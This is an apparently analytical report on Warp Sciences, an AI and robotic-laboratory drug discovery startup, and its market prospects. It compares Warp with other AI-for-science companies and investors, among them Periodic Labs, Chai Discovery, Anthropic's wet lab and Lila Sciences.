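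If OMB lists WuXi in December, Warp should get more inquiries almost immediately, because customers reacted to the Pentagon's label within days. Companies with federal grants or contracts would be the most likely to call. Warp could probably charge them more than a Chinese CRO does and use the income to develop its robots. But Warp has so few chemists that it would have to turn most of these companies away, and they would go to laboratories that could start at once. By the time the bans take effect in 2028, those laboratories may have hired enough people to keep the work.

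If OMB leaves WuXi off the list and the Pentagon doesn't try again, many drugmakers will go back to choosing labs mainly on price and speed. Warp would then have to sell to companies that worry about secrecy whatever the law says, or to startups that would pay more to save a few weeks. There may be enough of these customers to support a good small CRO, but they are unlikely to provide the yearly sales of about $290 million that, by the earlier rough estimate, would justify Warp's valuation.

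The worst outcome for Warp might be a surge in orders that doesn't last. If it hired 100 chemists in 2027 to serve customers leaving WuXi, and each chemist cost $250,000 a year, it would be spending $25 million a year on them. If a trade deal with China then removed the pressure to leave WuXi, those customers could take their next batch back to Shanghai.

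## Other science companies founded by people from OpenAI

At least four other science companies have a founder who once worked at OpenAI. The table compares them with Warp and gives the year each one started.

| Company | Founder from OpenAI | Field | Money raised | What it owns | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp Sciences (2026) | Kevin Weil, head of the science unit | Small-molecule drugs | $215 million | A laboratory, no drugs | None published |
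| Periodic Labs (2025) | Liam Fedus, head of post-training | Materials | At least $300 million | A laboratory and a model | A model that reads X-ray patterns, and customers in the chip industry |
| No name announced | Miles Wang, researcher | Drugs, perhaps new uses for old ones | Reported talks over $200 million, a figure Wang disputes | Nothing announced | None |
| Chai Discovery (2024) | Joshua Meier, researcher | Antibody drugs | Over $600 million | Models | About 16% of its designed antibodies work |
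| Living Carbon (2019) | Maddie Hall, special projects | Engineered trees | $36 million by 2023 | Modified poplars | Faster growth in a greenhouse |

### Periodic Labs

Periodic Labs is the most similar to Warp because it is building a laboratory to produce training data. Fedus trained as a physicist and joined OpenAI in 2022, where he helped create ChatGPT. From October 2024 he led post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. He left in March 2025, according to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026).

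His co-founder, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, came from Google DeepMind. He led the work behind GNoME, a system that in 2023 predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and picked out 380,000 as probably stable. GNoME only predicted materials, and Contrary Research describes Periodic as an attempt to close the gap between predicting a material and making it. Periodic's main goal is a superconductor that works at much higher temperatures than today's. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but the best one at normal pressure works only below about −138°C.

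Periodic's model reads the literature and runs simulations to narrow down the candidates. Robots make the most promising ones, instruments measure them, and the measurements go back into the model's training. ChatGPT learned partly from people's choices between pairs of answers, and Periodic wants its model to learn from experimental results instead. For example, the model might predict that two powders will form a particular crystal at 900°C. Training strengthens the reasoning behind that prediction if the X-ray pattern shows that the crystal formed, and weakens it if the furnace produced something else. Warp's data plan depends on this kind of retraining, which the GPT-5 experiment at Ginkgo didn't include.

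Periodic's chemistry is much easier to automate than Warp's. Its first laboratory makes materials by mixing powders and heating them until they react, and Cubuk has compared the dexterity this takes to that of airport coffee-making robots.

In mid-September 2026 Periodic released its first model, Neon, which has about a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Periodic trained Neon on data from its own laboratory to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns, and the model beat GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic had built. Critics of the A-Lab, whose paper Cubuk co-authored, had objected mainly to how the lab read such patterns.

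Neon's result supports Weil's argument about data, because a small company with its own experiments beat one of OpenAI's strongest models. But the benchmark probably resembles the data Neon trained on, so it's hard to know how well Neon would work with another laboratory's instruments. Identifying a material that somebody has already made is also easier than predicting which one to make, and Periodic has not announced a new superconductor.

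Periodic has already tried something similar to Warp's cameras. Early on, its scientists wore GoPros in the laboratory, but they didn't much like it, and the company switched to voice recordings and uploaded notebook pages. Warp would find it harder to switch because it wants to teach robots how hands move, but its chemists will know about the cameras before they take the job.

Fedus also said on the podcast summarized by 机器之心 that soon after Periodic's small laboratory opened, the staff had more data than they could make sense of. Weil says the models need to see more data. Fedus thinks AI can help interpret the data too, but Periodic's experience suggests that Warp will need to do more than record everything.

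Periodic plans to sell its models to manufacturers, and by March 2026 it reportedly had paying customers in the chip industry. Its founders say they don't know how well a model trained on superconductors would do with magnets. Warp faces the same uncertainty with its customers' molecules. If what a model learns from one material doesn't carry over to others, Periodic will have to build almost a separate model for each industry.

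Periodic raised $300 million in September 2025 at a post-money valuation of $1.3 billion. OpenAI did not invest, although Fedus had suggested it would, according to All Global News' *Periodic Labs Raises $300M*. By March 2026 Periodic was reportedly in talks to raise another $500 million at a $7 billion valuation, but as of June, Contrary Research had found no confirmation that the deal had closed.

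### Miles Wang's company

Wang doesn't seem to have announced anything about his company since the reports in July. He left Harvard to join OpenAI in March 2024 and worked on its reinforcement learning team. When TechCrunch reported that he was seeking about $200 million at a $2 billion valuation, he disputed the figures and the description of the company but offered no alternatives, according to Dina. Lightspeed, which was reportedly discussing leading the round, declined to comment. The talks may have changed or ended since.

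Several other OpenAI researchers planned to join him, which may be more informative about OpenAI than the valuation is. A company can lose one ambitious researcher at any time, but a group leaving together to work on drug discovery suggests they saw a better chance to do it elsewhere.

Two sources told TechCrunch that the company might look for new uses for drugs that were already approved or had failed in earlier trials. The best-known example is sildenafil, which Pfizer tested as a treatment for chest pain before selling it as Viagra. Such drugs already exist and have some safety record in people, so the company could skip lead optimization and would have little reason to hire Warp. It would still have to prove that the drug works for the new disease.

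This plan needs different data from Warp's. Records of patient outcomes in old trials would be more useful than robots, but drugmakers keep many of those records private. Old drugs can also be hard to make money from, because once the patent has expired, doctors can prescribe a cheap generic for the new use.

### Chai Discovery and Living Carbon

Joshua Meier, the chief executive of Chai Discovery, worked at OpenAI around 2018. He then developed protein models at Facebook and worked at the biotechnology company Absci before co-founding Chai in 2024. Another founder, Jack Dent, came from the payments company Stripe.

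Chai stayed close to OpenAI, though. Its team first worked in OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI has invested in it several times. *Chai Discovery raises $400M as AI drug discovery booms* (Dina, 2026) reports that the latest investment was in July 2026, when Chai raised $400 million at a valuation of $3.8 billion, nearly three times its valuation seven months earlier. In total, Chai has raised nearly three times as much as Warp.

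Chai designs antibodies, so it doesn't compete with Warp. eWEEK's *OpenAI-Backed Chai Discovery Lands $130M to Accelerate AI Molecule Design* puts the success rate of its Chai-2 model at 16%, while Nangia (2025), in *Lila Sciences*, gives 20%. At either rate, a customer testing 50 designs can expect several to work. Chai's main product is the model, and customers can send the designs to any competent laboratory for testing.

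Living Carbon, the oldest company in the table, has little to do with AI. Maddie Hall, who had worked on special projects at OpenAI, co-founded it in 2019, well before ChatGPT existed. The aim was to engineer trees that grow faster and so take more carbon dioxide out of the air. In a greenhouse trial, its best poplars grew about 50% more than ordinary ones.

### Are these companies a sign that science is leaving the large labs?

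OpenAI broke up its science unit, and the unit's head left to build a laboratory. Fedus argues that even a superintelligent system that had read everything would have only a list of hypotheses until somebody ran the experiments, and AI companies have traditionally not owned laboratories to run them in. Investors are now willing to pay for these laboratories.

Hornstein, Gardizy and Muppidi reported that many researchers had left OpenAI, Google and Meta in recent years to start research companies. They also reported that former Anthropic researchers were in talks to raise $175 million for Mirendil, a startup for AI research in fields such as biology and materials science.

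Living Carbon, Chai and Periodic all started before OpenAI announced Weil's unit in September 2025, so the unit's breakup can't explain them. Wang left after the breakup, but he had been on the reinforcement learning team. Of the five companies, the breakup can explain only Warp and perhaps, in part, Wang's.

Before founding their companies, Weil and Cubuk had led science research at large labs. Fedus had worked on chatbots, and Warp's Manohar Paluri had worked on images and language models at Meta. Because Fedus and Paluri moved into science from other parts of AI, the large labs lost good people but not science teams when they left. Neither of Warp's other two founders came from a large AI lab.

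Science companies are also a small part of what people start after leaving OpenAI. Thinking Machines Lab, a general AI company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025, more than all the companies in the table have raised together.

OpenAI has continued to produce scientific results. In October 2026 it released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, covering 17 fields, some with proofs that a computer can check. An unreleased model wrote them all, using on average about as much computing power per result as three hours of ChatGPT at its most intensive setting. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof related to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. More than 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for about 88 hours, according to 机器之心.

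This is good evidence that science hasn't left OpenAI, but mathematics needs a laboratory less than any other field. A narrower version of the claim could still be true, with theory staying at the large AI companies while experiments move to startups like Warp and Periodic.

### Anthropic's biology laboratory

In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic had quietly set up its own wet lab in the San Francisco Bay Area, which is strong evidence against the narrower claim. *While Issuing Warnings About AI-Made Bioweapons* (Phelan, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants Claude to direct robots through experiments with as little human help as possible. Reuters got the story from two anonymous sources, and Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, confirmed that the lab exists.

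Kauderer-Abrams gave much the same reason as Weil and Fedus. According to Phelan, he told Reuters that ideas in biology will have to pass a test in a real laboratory for some time yet. Weil and Fedus left a large AI company to build a laboratory, but Anthropic built one within the company, so the need for a laboratory can't by itself explain why someone would have to start a new company.

It may explain more at OpenAI, which has worked with outside laboratories. An employee who wanted to run a laboratory there would have had to persuade the company to change its approach. But neither Weil nor Fedus has publicly said that OpenAI turned down such a request.

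Anthropic hasn't said how large its laboratory is or what it has found. Kauderer-Abrams called the work "very early innings". He said Anthropic's drug work would stop short of clinical trials, where it would compete with drugmakers that might be its customers. A spokesperson told Reuters that the laboratory wasn't specifically for drug discovery. It could turn out to be a small facility for testing Claude and a few robots.

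But Anthropic's purchases suggest it is serious about biology. In April it reportedly paid about $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a young AI biotech company, and on 27 October it disclosed that it had bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy. Mithril's programs became Anthropic's first drug development of its own, according to Dogum in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*. Warp, by contrast, says it won't develop any drugs.

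On 20 October, two days before Warp launched, OpenAI also announced a deal to buy Orchestra Bio, to help its AI agents connect scientific findings with studies and decisions about drug development. It has led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, its partner in the GPT-5 cloning experiment, according to TechInformed. OpenAI therefore has a stake in some outside laboratory work, though apparently not in Warp's.

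People do move from large AI companies to science startups, but the large companies are also buying startups. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic is not in the table, but it has raised far more money than all the companies that are, and it also owns a laboratory. It is hard to treat departures from OpenAI as a sign that science is leaving large AI companies when one group that left built another large AI company.

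Isomorphic Labs, a drug company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, grew out of DeepMind. It raised $5 billion in November 2026, more than four times the combined total raised by the companies in the table. Demis Hassabis started Isomorphic without having to leave DeepMind.

### Lila Sciences and other companies with the same plan

The idea of joining AI to a robotic laboratory probably did not come from OpenAI. Lila Sciences, which also combines the two, started in 2023, two years before Periodic. None of the Lila founders Nangia lists came from OpenAI. The investment firm Flagship Pioneering, which also helped found Moderna, created Lila by merging two of its AI projects, one in biology and one in materials. Lila's chief scientist is George Church, a well-known Harvard geneticist.

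Lila's plan is broader than Warp's. Its models generate hypotheses and design experiments in biology, chemistry and materials. Automated laboratories run the experiments, and the models learn from the results. Companies pay to use the system, and Lila can license discoveries or start companies based on them. By the end of 2025 it had raised about $550 million and leased 235,500 square feet of laboratory space near Boston, about six times the size of Medra's robot laboratory.

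Lila's chief executive said that three people with no background in messenger RNA, the molecule in the main COVID vaccines, used the system to find sequences more than three times as efficient as those in the vaccines. It took them four months. Two scientists also reportedly found electrode materials that worked about as well as platinum for making hydrogen and cost a thousandth as much. As of December 2025, Lila hadn't published the data, so nobody outside the company could check how it had made these comparisons. People still had to supervise the machines.

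Radical AI is the materials company most similar to Periodic. It has robotic laboratories at the Brooklyn Navy Yard and an Air Force contract to look for alloys for hypersonic flight. CuspAI, a British company that uses AI to design materials, raised $450 million at a $2.6 billion valuation in July 2026, according to *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* (Dina, 2026).

This suggests that the founders from OpenAI joined an existing movement. AI models had become good enough to plan experiments, laboratory robots had become cheaper, and people in several places drew the same conclusion.

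### Easy money and the same investors

Venture capital explains at least part of the pattern. Nexithon Technologies counts 18 investors in Warp's round besides Lightspeed, all willing to buy into a company with no named customer. Several of the investors behind these companies have also backed more than one of them, or a large AI company as well:

- **Lightspeed** led Warp's round, was reportedly in talks with Wang, and helped lead Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025. It also invested in Periodic.
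- **Andreessen Horowitz** led Periodic's round and was in talks to help lead Mirendil's. It has also invested in Boltz, which makes AI models for biology.
- **Menlo Ventures** invested in Warp and Chai.
- **Nvidia** invested in Periodic, Lila and Radical AI, all of which are likely to need its chips.

Lightspeed's *Periodic Labs* lists the firm's investment in Periodic as a 2025 Series A, but Periodic has disclosed only its seed round, so it may have raised more than $300 million.

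Lightspeed's investments show that it expects AI to matter in science, but not that it expects the work to leave the large labs. It has invested in both Anthropic and startups, so it can profit in either case. A large AI fund would naturally spread its money this way, and Lightspeed will keep appearing as an investor in companies that researchers start.

Investors also pay more for famous founders. Periodic and Radical AI had similar plans to find materials using AI and robots, and they raised their first large rounds within about two months of each other in 2025. Periodic, whose founders include a creator of ChatGPT and the leader of GNoME, raised $300 million, while Radical AI raised $55 million. Fortune (2026) reported that Radical Numerics, which trains AI on DNA and other biological data, had raised a $50 million seed round. Its founder, Eric Nguyen, came from a Stanford PhD program.

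These companies differ in other ways, so having a founder from OpenAI doesn't fully explain the funding gap. Lila and CuspAI raised hundreds of millions without one. Still, for a senior person at OpenAI interested in science, the chance to raise that much must be a strong reason to leave, even if OpenAI would have let them do the same work there.

Private investors seem to value these companies more highly than the stock market does. Schrödinger, which sells software for simulating molecules, had $256 million in revenue in 2025 and a stock market value of $1.1 billion in June 2026. Warp's investors valued Warp at nearly four-fifths of that. If Periodic's reported $7 billion deal went through, Periodic would be worth more than twice as much as Schrödinger and Recursion, an AI drug company, combined. AI drug companies have still been able to go public, though. Iambic raised $150 million in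 its October listing, according to *Iambic CEO on taking an AI drug company public* (Bell, 2026).

In January, Fortune (2026) attributed the latest investment in AI drug companies to the success of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. That explains investors' interest in Isomorphic and Chai fairly well, but it explains the funding for laboratories less well, because AlphaFold's developers could train it on the public archive of protein structures and didn't need to build a laboratory.

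Periodic's lead investor gave a reason closer to Weil's. In September 2025, Midha wrote in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that AI models were "still terrible at physics, chemistry" and many applied fields. General models have since done well at protein design and docking, so investing on the basis of the same argument is riskier today.

If people leave mainly because money is easy to raise, far fewer should leave when investors become more cautious. If they leave because they can't have a laboratory, Anthropic should be better than OpenAI at keeping its biologists. Hornstein and colleagues found that relatively few researchers had left Anthropic, but most AI researchers don't work on biology, so the laboratory is unlikely to be the reason.
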